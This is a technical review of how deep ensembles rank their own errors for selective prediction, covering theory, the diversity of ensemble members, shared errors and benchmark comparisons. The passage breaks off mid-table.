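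The paper's own test of its components does not show whether the members' disagreement adds anything to averaged confidence. It compares averaged confidence, a fixed combination of signals and DEGRE on two datasets. The fixed combination improves on averaged confidence for head CT, with an AURC of 0.0282, but is worse for SARS-CoV-2, at 0.0081 compared with 0.0058. The paper labels this combination ODIN, the name of a method for recognizing unfamiliar inputs, so the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of disagreement. A more direct experiment would train the small network twice, once on averaged confidence alone and once with the variance of member probabilities added. Only the second version could distinguish input A from input B, and the difference in AURC between the two would measure how much disagreement helps.

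## Why averaging moves errors down the ranking

Averaged confidence has the best support among these scores, but its definition doesn't guarantee that it ranks errors lower than a single network's confidence does. The standard argument for ensembles is that if a loss is a convex function of the predicted probabilities, the loss of the averaged prediction is never greater than the members' average loss (Jensen's inequality). Cross-entropy and the Brier score are convex in this sense, but the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is not.

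Averaging can make an ensemble wrong on an input that most of its members classify correctly. For example, in a two-class task, three members might assign probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05 to the true class. Two of the three are correct, so their average 0/1 loss is one third. The averaged probability is only 0.36, so the ensemble is wrong and its loss is 1. Cross-entropy still improves, falling from an average of 1.45 for the members to 1.03 for the ensemble.

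Selective risk is even harder to analyse, because whether an input counts depends on how its confidence compares with that of every other input. *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (Ding, Cao and Luo, 2023) gave the first proof that an ensemble has lower selective risk than its members over some range of coverage. Earlier work on the plain error rate had avoided the convexity problem by assuming that the networks' estimation errors are unbiased, identically distributed and uncorrelated, which is implausible for networks that learn the same task from the same data. Ding, Cao and Luo replaced these assumptions with others taken from an experiment.

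### Where the gain arises

The experiment used three image and three text datasets. The image classifiers were VGG-16 networks, a standard convolutional design, and the text classifiers were fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, a pretrained language model. Each ensemble had five members. The table compares the AURC of a single network with that of the ensemble, averaged over three trials.

| Dataset | Task | Network | One network | Five networks | Reduction |
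|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | VGG-16 | 0.0066 | 0.0051 | 23% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | VGG-16 | 0.0793 | 0.0673 | 15% |
| SVHN | House numbers | VGG-16 | 0.0047 | 0.0037 | 21% |
| MRPC | Do two texts mean the same? | BERT-base | 0.0654 | 0.0561 | 14% |
| QNLI | Does a paragraph answer a question? | BERT-base | 0.0222 | 0.0173 | 22% |
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | BERT-base | 0.0515 | 0.0465 | 10% |

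To find out which inputs produce this gain, Ding, Cao and Luo sorted the test inputs by the members' disagreement,

$$S(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert p_m-\bar p\rVert^2}$$

which puts inputs in the same order as the variance of member probabilities. They split the inputs at the median and built two hybrid classifiers. One used the ensemble's prediction for the half with more disagreement and a single member's prediction for the rest, and the other did the reverse.

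On all six datasets, the first hybrid's risk-coverage curve almost coincided with the full ensemble's, and the second hybrid's almost coincided with the single member's. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from the half of the inputs on which the members differ most. The pattern also held for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet on CIFAR-10, for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and for an ensemble of 20.

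Part of this result is unavoidable, because where five networks give almost the same probabilities, replacing any one network's output with their average changes almost nothing. On these datasets, disagreement is close to zero for most inputs, with a long tail of larger values. The experiment is still useful because it shows that a theory can treat the inputs the networks agree on as fixed and study only how averaging affects the rest.

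The finding is also consistent with disagreement performing poorly as a rejection score, because averaged confidence already falls when one member's confidence is low.

### Why a hard input rarely gets high averaged confidence

The proof simplifies the experiment by dividing all inputs into two kinds. On a definite input, every member outputs exactly the same probabilities. On an ambiguous input, the members' outputs vary. Ding, Cao and Luo then make three assumptions:

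1. **Correlation and diversity.** Every input is definite or ambiguous, and on ambiguous inputs the joint probability density of the members' outputs is finite everywhere.
2. **Hardness.** Among a single member's most confident answers, those on ambiguous inputs are wrong more often than those on definite inputs.
3. **Confidence.** A single member gives confidence close to 1 to some inputs of both kinds.

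The first assumption allows the members' outputs on ambiguous inputs to be strongly correlated, which the older analyses did not allow. It excludes only extreme cases, such as members that are exact copies of each other, whose outputs would all lie on one line and have infinite density there.

The main step of the proof is simple arithmetic. If the averaged probability of a class is at least $t$, the $M$ members' probabilities for it must sum to at least $Mt$. No member can contribute more than 1, so each one must give at least

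$$Mt-(M-1)$$

If five members average 0.99, each must give a probability of at least 4.95 − 4 = 0.95. If one member gives 0.50, the average cannot exceed (4 + 0.50)/5 = 0.90, even if the other four give 1.

So a very confident average requires all five networks to be in a narrow range at once, and a finite density makes this rare on ambiguous inputs. Let $\kappa_E$ be the averaged confidence and $B$ the highest value of the joint density for each class, summed over the classes. The lemma then states

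$$P(\kappa_E \geq t \mid \text{ambiguous}) \leq M^{M-1}B\,(1-t)^M$$

With five members, raising $t$ from 0.99 to 0.999 divides the right-hand side by 100,000. The same change divides a single member's chance of exceeding $t$ on an ambiguous input by only about ten, because under the third assumption that chance falls in proportion to $1-t$ as $t$ approaches 1. Averaging does not change confidence on definite inputs, because the members' outputs are identical there.

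Histograms of confidence on the six datasets agree with the lemma. After averaging, high-disagreement inputs almost disappear from the top confidence bin, while the number of low-disagreement inputs there hardly changes. This is a weak test, because the average for an input with large disagreement can never be very close to 1. The hardness assumption, however, could easily have failed. If a network's confident answers were as reliable on ambiguous inputs as on others, averaging would move the ambiguous inputs down the ranking for no benefit. To test the assumption, Ding, Cao and Luo counted an input as ambiguous if its disagreement was at least 0.001 for images or 0.01 for text. On every dataset, the single network made more errors on the ambiguous group at confidence thresholds near 1.

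### From high confidence to lower risk

The lemma leads to a bound on the ensemble's selective risk $R_E$ at threshold $t$. If $R$ and $\kappa$ are the selective risk and confidence of a single member,

$$R_E(t) \leq R(t\mid\text{definite}) + \frac{\gamma(1-t)^M}{\gamma(1-t)^M+P(\kappa\geq t,\ \text{definite})}$$

with $\gamma = M^{M-1}B\,P(\text{ambiguous})$. The first term is the error rate of a single member on the definite inputs it accepts. The second is an upper limit on the share of ambiguous inputs among those that the ensemble accepts. It counts every accepted ambiguous input as an error, which is the worst case.

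Suppose 40% of inputs are ambiguous, the ensemble has five members, and half of all inputs are definite and have confidence of at least 0.99. If $B$ is 10,000, at most 0.05% of the inputs accepted at that threshold are ambiguous. If $B$ is ten million, the bound is 33%, which is not very informative. More varied members spread the density more evenly, which lowers $B$ and tightens the bound.

As the threshold approaches 1, the second term vanishes and the ensemble's risk is at most the member's risk on definite inputs. The member's risk stays above that level because its most confident answers still include ambiguous inputs, on which it makes more errors. This gives the theorem that, under the three assumptions, there is some coverage $\varphi_0 > 0$ below which the ensemble always has strictly lower selective risk than a single member at the same coverage.

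Averaging lowers confidence on many inputs, so the ensemble needs a lower threshold than a single network to answer the same number of them, and the two should be compared at equal coverage. Suppose a single network's 100 most confident answers include 80 on definite inputs, with an error rate of 1%, and 20 on ambiguous inputs, with an error rate of 10%. It makes 2.8 errors on average. If the ensemble's top 100 contains 99 definite inputs and one ambiguous input, and the error rates are the same, it makes about 1.1. The ensemble can do this without correcting any answers. Most of the 19 ambiguous answers that dropped out were right, and the exchange reduces errors only because their replacements are right more often.

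### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes that $\varphi_0$ exists but does not give its size, and a guarantee that held only below 1% coverage would have little practical value. Ding, Cao and Luo calculated how far their bound extends for a range of hypothetical values of $B$. On CIFAR-10, it guarantees an advantage up to about 74% coverage if $B$ is 1,000 and up to 60% if $B$ is 100 million, but gives no guarantee if $B$ is a billion. On CIFAR-100, it never extends beyond 32% coverage, and on MNLI it gives no guarantee once $B$ reaches a million.

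They did not estimate $B$, which would take many networks and far more data. Five probabilities would have a density of 100 million if they all fell within a cube with sides of about 0.025. Since $B$ depends on the density's highest peak, one tight cluster of similar outputs is enough to make it that large. Trained networks often give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so the formal guarantee may be empty for some real ensembles.

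In the experiments, the advantage extended much further than the proof requires. The ensemble had lower selective risk at every coverage on five of the six datasets. The exception was MRPC, where it did worse than the single network at around 30% and 90% coverage. Ding, Cao and Luo attribute this to the small test set of about 400 examples. At 30% coverage the system answers about 120 of them, so one extra mistake raises the risk by almost a percentage point. The explanation is reasonable, but they could not collect more data to confirm it.

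They explain the high-coverage case informally. In their experiments, definite inputs were numerous and nearly always had confidence close to 1. After averaging, these inputs occupy a narrow range of confidence at the top of the ranking, with the ambiguous ones below. Risk should therefore stay low until coverage reaches roughly the fraction of inputs that are definite. None of the three assumptions implies that definite inputs are this common or classified this confidently.

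Definite inputs are also an idealization, because real networks never give exactly identical outputs. More importantly, averaging can't help with mistakes on definite inputs, and the first term of the risk bound includes these shared errors in full. The theorem assumes the division between shared and varying outputs and does not explain why separately trained networks differ on particular inputs.

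### More accuracy or a better order

Both the theorem and the AURC reductions concern selective risk, which falls when the ensemble corrects answers as well as when it ranks errors lower. A further experiment by Ding, Cao and Luo helps separate these two effects. On CIFAR-10, they compared an ensemble of four standard networks with one larger VGG-16, which had twice as many filters or units in each hidden layer and about four times as many parameters. The ensemble and the larger network had similar error rates at full coverage.

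| Model | AURC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| One large VGG-16 | 0.0089 |
| One standard VGG-16 | 0.0070 |
| Four standard VGG-16 networks, averaged | 0.0049 |

The large network's AURC was 81% higher than the five-member ensemble's, a gap of 0.0040. At the ensemble's 5.3% error rate, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of only 0.0014, so a small difference in accuracy could not account for the gap. The large network was even worse than one standard network, mainly because it made more errors among its confident answers. This is a single comparison on one dataset, but it shows that the same accuracy and a similar number of parameters do not guarantee equally good rankings. It also fits the result of Schweighofer and colleagues, who lowered one network's selective risk by ranking its unchanged answers with scores from ten networks.

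### Errors that no score can move

To measure how far any of these rankings falls short of a perfect one, Rabanser and Papernot define the gap at coverage $c$ as the accuracy of a perfect ranking minus the accuracy that the classifier achieves. A perfect ranking puts every error last, which usually requires information that the inputs don't contain. The best realistic score is the true probability $\eta_h(x)$ that the classifier's answer to input $x$ is right.

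If $A_c$ is the set of inputs that the system accepts and $A_c^*$ the equally large set with the highest values of $\eta_h$, the ranking error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X)\mid X\in A_c^*]-\mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X)\mid X\in A_c]$$

Suppose a classifier has a 95% chance of being right on half of its inputs and a 65% chance on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 80%. At 50% coverage, a perfect ranking would reach 100% accuracy. The best realistic score accepts the easier half and reaches 95%, while a random score stays at 80%. The random score is 20 points below the perfect ranking, and a better score could remove at most 15 of those points, which are ranking error.

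Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap measured on $n$ test examples by a sum of four terms,

$$\widehat\Delta(c) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{noise}}(c)+\varepsilon_{\text{model}}(c)+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c)+\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term is label noise, the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs. The second is meant to measure how far the model falls short of that classifier, for example because it has too little capacity. The last is sampling error, $C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ for some constant $C$, which halves when the test set is four times as large. An additional term covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

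The formula for the second term does not match its description. For two classes, with $\eta$ the true probability of class 1 and $\eta_h$ that of the class the classifier chooses, the paper defines the term as the average of $|\eta_h-\eta|$. This is zero whenever the classifier chooses class 1, even if the other class is likelier. If every input has a 10% chance of being in class 1 and the classifier always chooses class 1, the gap at 10% coverage is 90 points, but the noise, capacity and ranking terms add up to only 10. Replacing the formula with $\max(\eta,1-\eta)-\eta_h$, the accuracy lost by not choosing the likelier class, restores the bound. Even then, the terms are upper limits, so they don't determine exactly what share of a measured gap each cause produces.

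The distinction between noise and ranking still matters in practice, as the SVHN results show. Ding, Cao and Luo inspected the 73 training images that were hardest for their network to learn and judged all of them to be mislabelled, compared with one in 50 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then removed the mislabelled images they found among the hardest 1% of the SVHN training and test sets and retrained the networks. The ensemble's AURC fell from 0.0037 to 0.0006, a much larger change than averaging had produced, and averaging now reduced the AURC by 48% instead of 21%. Some of the improvement comes from deleting hard test images, which networks tend to get wrong, but the result suggests that wrong labels had hidden much of the ensemble's benefit. When a network confidently reads a mislabelled digit correctly, the prediction counts as an error near the top of the ranking, and adding members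 to the ensemble does not remove that error.

### Why recalibration cannot do the same

Many recalibration methods adjust a network's confidence by passing each score $s$ through an increasing function $\phi$. If $\phi$ is strictly increasing, then $\phi(s)\geq\phi(\tau)$ exactly when $s\geq\tau$, where $\tau$ is the acceptance threshold, so the system accepts the same inputs and its risk-coverage curve does not change. If $\phi$ has flat stretches, it creates ties, which lose information about the order.

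Temperature scaling is a partial exception. In a three-class example from Rabanser and Papernot, raw outputs of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another give confidences of 0.576 and 0.512. At a temperature of 3, the confidences become 0.411 and 0.428, so the order reverses. Whether this happens depends on how the remaining probability is divided between the other classes, and Rabanser and Papernot expect few pairs of inputs to switch order.

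Averaging adds information that a single network's outputs don't contain. Suppose one member gives two inputs the same confidence of 0.99. The other four also give 0.99 for the first input, but 0.97, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 for the second. The averages are 0.99 and 0.77. No function of the first member's confidence could separate the two inputs, because that confidence is the same for both.

Rabanser and Papernot tested the difference on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. They compared single-model confidence, temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and ensembles of five. Self-adaptive training gradually replaces the training labels with the network's own predictions and adds an extra output for abstaining. The table gives E-AURC and expected calibration error (ECE), the average difference between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions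 by confidence. Lower is better for both. The values come from Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes the same experiment.

| Network | Measure | Single-model confidence | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | E-AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| CNN | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | E-AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
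| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | E-AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

The CNN shows most clearly that calibration and ranking are separate. Temperature scaling removed 94% of its calibration error but lowered its E-AURC by only 0.001. Because temperature scaling leaves every answer unchanged, that small drop comes entirely from the change in confidence scores. The ensemble was less well calibrated than the temperature-scaled network but ranked its answers much better.

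The ensemble reduced E-AURC by 24% for the CNN, 21% for ResNet-18 and 16% for WideResNet-50. These gains are harder to interpret because the ensemble also changed some of the answers, and E-AURC tends to fall as accuracy rises. The gains from self-adaptive training are hard to interpret for the same reason. It came within 0.002 of the ensemble's E-AURC on the two larger designs while using one network instead of five. Replacing the CNN with a single ResNet-18 lowered E-AURC far more than averaging five CNNs did, so averaging is a poor substitute for a network that suits the task.

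Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a network's internal features held information about errors that the scores didn't capture. They trained a small second network on a held-out 20% of the training data to predict from a ResNet-18's features whether its answer was wrong. On CIFAR-100, this predictor's advantage over single-model confidence grew during training, with or without temperature scaling, but it gained almost none over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, the ensemble was the only method over which it gained little. The test measures squared error, which improves with better calibration as well as better ranking, and the results show the change in advantage since the first training epoch, not the total advantage. They therefore support the view that averaging recovers information about errors that one network's confidence doesn't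 capture, but they don't show how close the ensemble's ranking is to the best possible one.

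## What makes the members differ, and the errors they share

The members of a deep ensemble share a design and training data, so they differ only because of chance events during training. Averaging relies on these differences, so it cannot lower the many errors the members share in the confidence ranking.

### Different starts, different functions

Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them to lower the loss on small batches of examples. The loss has many low regions, and the starting weights largely determine which one a run reaches. Networks from different regions fit the training examples about equally well but can make different predictions on new inputs. The order of the examples also affects the result, because each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction.

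Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured these differences with three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They compared separately trained networks with checkpoints, which are copies saved during a single run. The weight vectors of separate runs were almost at right angles to each other, and their predictions disagreed much more than those of checkpoints. The disagreement is stronger evidence than the angles, because renumbering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, gives a very different weight vector but exactly the same predictions.

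Fort and colleagues also tried to get varied networks from a single trained one. They moved its weights in random directions, applied dropout, and sampled new weights from normal distributions fitted to the last steps of training. Some of these networks were far from the original in weight space, but their predictions stayed close to the original's. The table shows how much five networks from each source differed on SVHN house numbers after training on CIFAR-10, measured by mutual information up to a constant factor.

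| Source of the five networks | Divergence of predictions |
|---|---|
| Separate runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one network | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution with independent weights | 0.034 |

None of these networks had learned to read digits, so the figures measure how much their functions differ, but not how well those differences indicate errors.

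In a separate experiment, Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the data independently. Both made the predictions differ, but the starting weights mattered more. Data order had a larger effect at high learning rates, where each batch moves the weights further.

Variation around each network can still improve a small ensemble. Fort and colleagues found that combining this variation with separate training runs worked better than separate runs alone. But *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* tested ensembles of Bayesian networks, which represent uncertainty about their own weights, and found that plain deep ensembles did better on familiar data once the ensembles were large enough.

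### Why resampling the data adds little

Bagging trains each member on its own random sample of the data. This works well for decision trees, which change a lot when the data change and would otherwise be nearly identical. Neural networks already differ because they start from different weights, and training on fewer examples hurts them more.

*Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) compared the two sources of variety. The table gives percent accuracy for ensembles of four networks on the CIFAR datasets and five on ImageNet. Network in Network is an early convolutional design.

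| Network and dataset | One network | Random starts | Bagging, same start | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| AlexNet type, ImageNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| Network in Network, ImageNet | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

The cleanest comparison is between random starts and the last column, because only the data sampling differs. Bagging lowered accuracy in all four cases, by 1.8 to 4.8 points. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 31,500 images with no duplicates, which is about the number of distinct images in a bagged sample. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the loss came mainly from the missing images.

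Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, found that bagging gave no benefit over simpler ensembles even after they adjusted for the number of distinct examples, so missing data does not explain why it fails to help. A likely reason is that resampling adds less variety than training itself does. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated both contributions by training several networks on each of several versions of a training set, randomly reweighted so that every example stayed in use. They then split the total mutual information into a part due to the data and a part due to the random seed, which controls the starting weights and data order.

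| Task | Data part relative to seed part |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 |
| Skin lesions, 900 training images | 0.55 |
| News topics | 0.42 |

The ImageNet ratio is probably too high. With only four networks per version of the data, some seed variation remains after averaging and counts towards the data part, which alone could produce a ratio of about 0.25. An ordinary deep ensemble reproduced the seed part well, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 across inputs. These results concern the amount of disagreement, which mutual information measures, and mutual information was a relatively poor rejection score in the tests described earlier.

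### Rewarding disagreement

For losses such as cross-entropy, an ensemble's loss equals its members' average loss minus a measure of their diversity. Training for more diversity therefore lowers the ensemble's loss only if it increases diversity by more than it increases the members' average loss. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalized disagreement.

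Rewarding disagreement during training improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. Among ensembles of large networks such as ResNet-18, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks had an accuracy of 71.49% with ordinary training, 71.10% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.16% with a strong one. Penalizing disagreement usually did not harm the ensembles of large networks.

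Large classifiers are right and confident on most inputs, so ensemble members cannot usefully disagree on those inputs. Suppose four members all give the correct class a probability of 0.99. They can only differ much more if at least one becomes less confident. If one drops to 0.59, the average falls to 0.89, and if several drop, the ensemble's answer may change. A useful reward for disagreement would apply only to the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, but that would require already knowing which inputs those are.

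Abe and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at the test images on which the reward produced the most disagreement. An ordinary ensemble classified most of them correctly. Ordinary ensembles of small networks did too, but small networks make fewer confident, correct predictions that disagreement can spoil. Large regression ensembles could benefit from the reward because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

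In selective prediction, the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 would move a correct answer down the ranking towards the errors, making the ranking worse even if no answer changed. Abe and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration and the usual losses, but not AURC, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Combining different architectures creates variety without a penalty on each member. Abe and colleagues found that mixed ensembles were slightly better than single-architecture ensembles whose members performed equally well. Using stronger networks helped much more, although the strongest networks made very similar predictions.

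### Training the members as one model

Another approach is to train all the members together to minimize the loss of their averaged prediction. Training them separately gives better results, even though the averaged prediction is the one that matters in use. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on ImageNet with eight ensembles. Joint training lowered accuracy in every case, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. For example, five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly.

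The failure is easiest to see in regression. Suppose the target is 10 and two members both predict 10. If one shifts to 15 and the other to 5, the average is still 10 and the joint loss is still zero. The members' average squared error rises to 25, but so does their measured diversity, which the joint loss subtracts. Training on the joint loss therefore doesn't correct the opposite errors. Jeffares and colleagues call this "learner collusion".

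Experiments on four tabular regression datasets used a loss that moves gradually from separate to joint training. Diversity rose sharply close to fully joint training. Subtracting each member's constant offset typically removed around half of this diversity. Leaving out a few members at test time greatly increased the error, because the remaining members' errors no longer cancelled out. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training also produced a larger gap between training and test loss.

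Offsets like these are useless for error detection. If two members always differ by 10, they disagree equally on easy and hard inputs.

A recent method makes ensemble members differ without directly rewarding disagreement. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) train each member on the highest-loss examples in every batch, and vary the share kept from member to member. With five members and the default settings, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. This prepares the members for different degrees of distribution shift, on the assumption that hard training examples resemble future unusual cases. Wang and colleagues report better selective classification on medical images than with an ordinary deep ensemble. But they measure the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty by mutual information, so the result does not show that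 their method is better than an ordinary ensemble that uses averaged confidence.

### Errors that every member makes

Suppose five networks classify two scans as benign, with these probabilities for both:

0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99

The first scan shows a malignant nodule and the second a benign one. For both, every member predicts benign, the averaged confidence is 0.98, and the mutual information is about 0.001 nats. Any score calculated from the members' outputs must give the two scans the same value, even a score that another network has learned from past errors. The members correctly classify a third scan as benign, with probabilities of 0.85, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.99. Its averaged confidence is 0.92, so it would go to a radiologist before the scan with the missed cancer.

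Exact ties are rare, but the same problem affects groups of inputs with similar outputs. Suppose 1,000 inputs have outputs much like those of the first scan, and 20 of the predictions are wrong. A score can help only if the small differences in output are related to the errors. Otherwise about one in 50 of the accepted predictions will be wrong, however many of the 1,000 the system rejects. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, warns of the same problem in regression. When the members' solutions are highly correlated, the ensemble reports little uncertainty even if their shared prediction is inaccurate.

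Separately trained networks share many errors. If two networks with 90% accuracy made independent errors on a ten-class task, and chose at random among the wrong classes, they would disagree on 18.9% of inputs. Fort and colleagues derived this limit and found that real networks disagree less often. Lee and colleagues measured shared errors more directly by recording how often at least one member was right. On the remaining inputs, every member was wrong. The last column shows what share of inputs every member would get wrong if their errors were independent.

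| Ensemble with random starts | One network wrong | All members wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small CNNs, CIFAR-10 | 22.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Four Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 39.8% | 21.4% | 2.5% |
| Five AlexNet type, ImageNet | 43.2% | 29.6% | 1.5% |
| Five Network in Network, ImageNet | 41.1% | 26.4% | 1.2% |

Between 44% and 68% of an average member's errors were therefore errors for all the others too. These networks are old and have high error rates, and modern ones would have lower figures in every column. Some overlap is unavoidable because blurred or mislabelled images are hard for any network.

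Not all of these shared failures are invisible. *United We Stand* (2023) points out that networks which fail on the same input may each choose a different wrong class. If five members give 0.98 to five different classes, no class averages much more than 0.2, and the system rejects the input. The dangerous cases are those in which the members choose the same wrong class. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a rate for these, called average wrong agreement. For $N$ inputs with true labels $y_n$, and with $\hat y_{i,n}$ the class that member $i$ chooses for input $n$, it is

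$$\frac{1}{N\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_{i,n}=\hat y_{j,n}\neq y_n]$$

In the paper's example, five members classify three inputs, which gives 30 pairs of predictions. Both members are wrong in 19 pairs, with the same answer in 12 and different answers in seven. The average wrong agreement counts only the 12, so it is 0.40. Even this rate overstates the errors that the ensemble's confidence would fail to flag, since members can agree on a wrong class with low confidence. A measure for selective prediction would count only the shared errors whose averaged confidence is above the threshold.

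### What another member adds

More members make the average steadier, but each contributes less than the one before. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, derived the rate for cross-entropy. For one input, let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance, over possible training runs, of the probability that a network gives to the true class. If the members are independent runs, their average has variance $\sigma^2/M$, and expanding the logarithm around $\mu$ gives an expected loss of

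$$-\log\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2M}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{M^2}\right)$$

Adding members reduces only the second term. If the loss follows this $1/M$ pattern from the first member on, two members achieve 50% of the possible improvement, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. When all runs make the same error in the same way, $\sigma^2$ is close to zero and the loss stays near $-\log\mu$. For the missed cancer, where $\mu=0.02$, the loss is about 3.9 for any number of members.

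Lobacheva and colleagues then trained VGG and WideResNet networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with at least 64 VGG networks or 12 WideResNets of each width. The loss closely followed $c+bM^a$ at every ensemble size they tried, with $a$ slightly above the predicted −1, so the loss fell a little more slowly than predicted as the ensemble grew. The possible gain $b$ shrank for the widest WideResNets. They suspected insufficient regularization but thought wider networks might also differ less from each other.

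The proof covers cross-entropy, not error rates or AURC, but the ImageNet error rates measured by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues follow the same pattern. A $1/M$ curve through their results for one network (22.2%) and five networks (19.1%) predicts 18.7% for ten, which is the error rate they measured. Five members remain a common choice, and the 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes diminishing returns beyond five.

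Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, examined what an ensemble approaches as $M$ grows. They studied random-feature regression, a simplified neural network in which only the last layer learns. When each member has more features than there are training examples and fits them exactly, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as a single, infinitely wide model $h_\infty$. For a fixed target $y$, the expected squared error of $M$ members is then

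$$(h_\infty(x)-y)^2+\frac{v(x)}{M}$$

where $v(x)$ is the variance of one member's prediction. If the target is 10, $h_\infty$ predicts 13 and the variance is 4, the expected squared error is 13 for one member, 9.8 for five and 9 for infinitely many. Most of the error is there from the start, and no number of members removes it.

The variance $v(x)$ measures how far the members typically are from $h_\infty$, which is how much their predictions would change if they were much wider. It does not measure how far $h_\infty$ is from the truth. If $h_\infty$ correctly predicted 10 for a second input with the same target and variance, that input would get the same disagreement score, even though the ensemble's error on it would fall towards zero as members were added. The result is only approximate for real networks, because they learn their features. Still, in experiments on house prices, Dern and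 colleagues found that large ensembles of neural networks came close to a single very wide network once the members had more parameters than training examples.

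## How ensembles compare with other rejection methods in tests

Deep ensembles come first or close to first in most large tests that include them. Compared with a single network's own confidence, they reduce AURC by anywhere from nothing to more than half. Part of this gain comes from higher accuracy rather than better ranking of errors. Their reputation is strongest on shifted data, but much of it rests on measures that combine error ranking with calibration.

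### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison on familiar data, covering 18 rejection methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones. Earlier comparisons covered at most seven methods and ten datasets. Some methods change how the network learns. For example, self-adaptive training adds an output for abstaining, and SelectiveNet adds one that is used to select which inputs to accept at a chosen coverage. Other methods train a second model to predict the first one's errors. The simplest methods compute a score from a classifier's ordinary outputs. They include single-model confidence and two versions of a ten-member deep ensemble.

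Pugnana and colleagues used the same architecture for all methods on a given dataset, and the ensembles reused the settings tuned for a single network. They trained on 60% of each dataset, tuned on 10%, set thresholds on another 10%, and tested on the remaining 20%. They chose thresholds for seven target coverages between 70% and 99%.

The two ensemble versions differ in their rejection score. The first, ENS, uses the entropy of the members' outputs. The second, ENS+SR, takes its suffix from "softmax response", another name for single-model confidence, and its formula is

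$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_y p_m(y)$$

The ENS+SR formula averages each member's largest probability, whereas averaged confidence is the largest probability after averaging. The two are equal when all members prefer the same class, and ENS+SR is higher when they don't. In the earlier example, the members gave the first class of input B probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.41 and 0.01. Their confidences are 0.99, 0.99, 0.59 and 0.99, which average 0.89, although the averaged confidence is only 0.60. A system that follows the formula would accept B at a much higher threshold than input A, on which all four members agree with a confidence of 0.60.

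Pugnana and colleagues report each method's selective risk as a fraction of the risk from always guessing the most common class. The table gives the averages for ENS+SR, single-model confidence and REG, one of the weakest methods. REG trains the classifier on half the training data and uses the other half to train a second model that predicts the classifier's loss.

| Datasets | Target coverage | ENS+SR | One network's confidence | REG |
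|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 99% | 0.485 | 0.488 | 0.544 |
| Two classes | 70% | 0.365 | 0.363 | 0.529 |
| More than two classes | 99% | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.256 |
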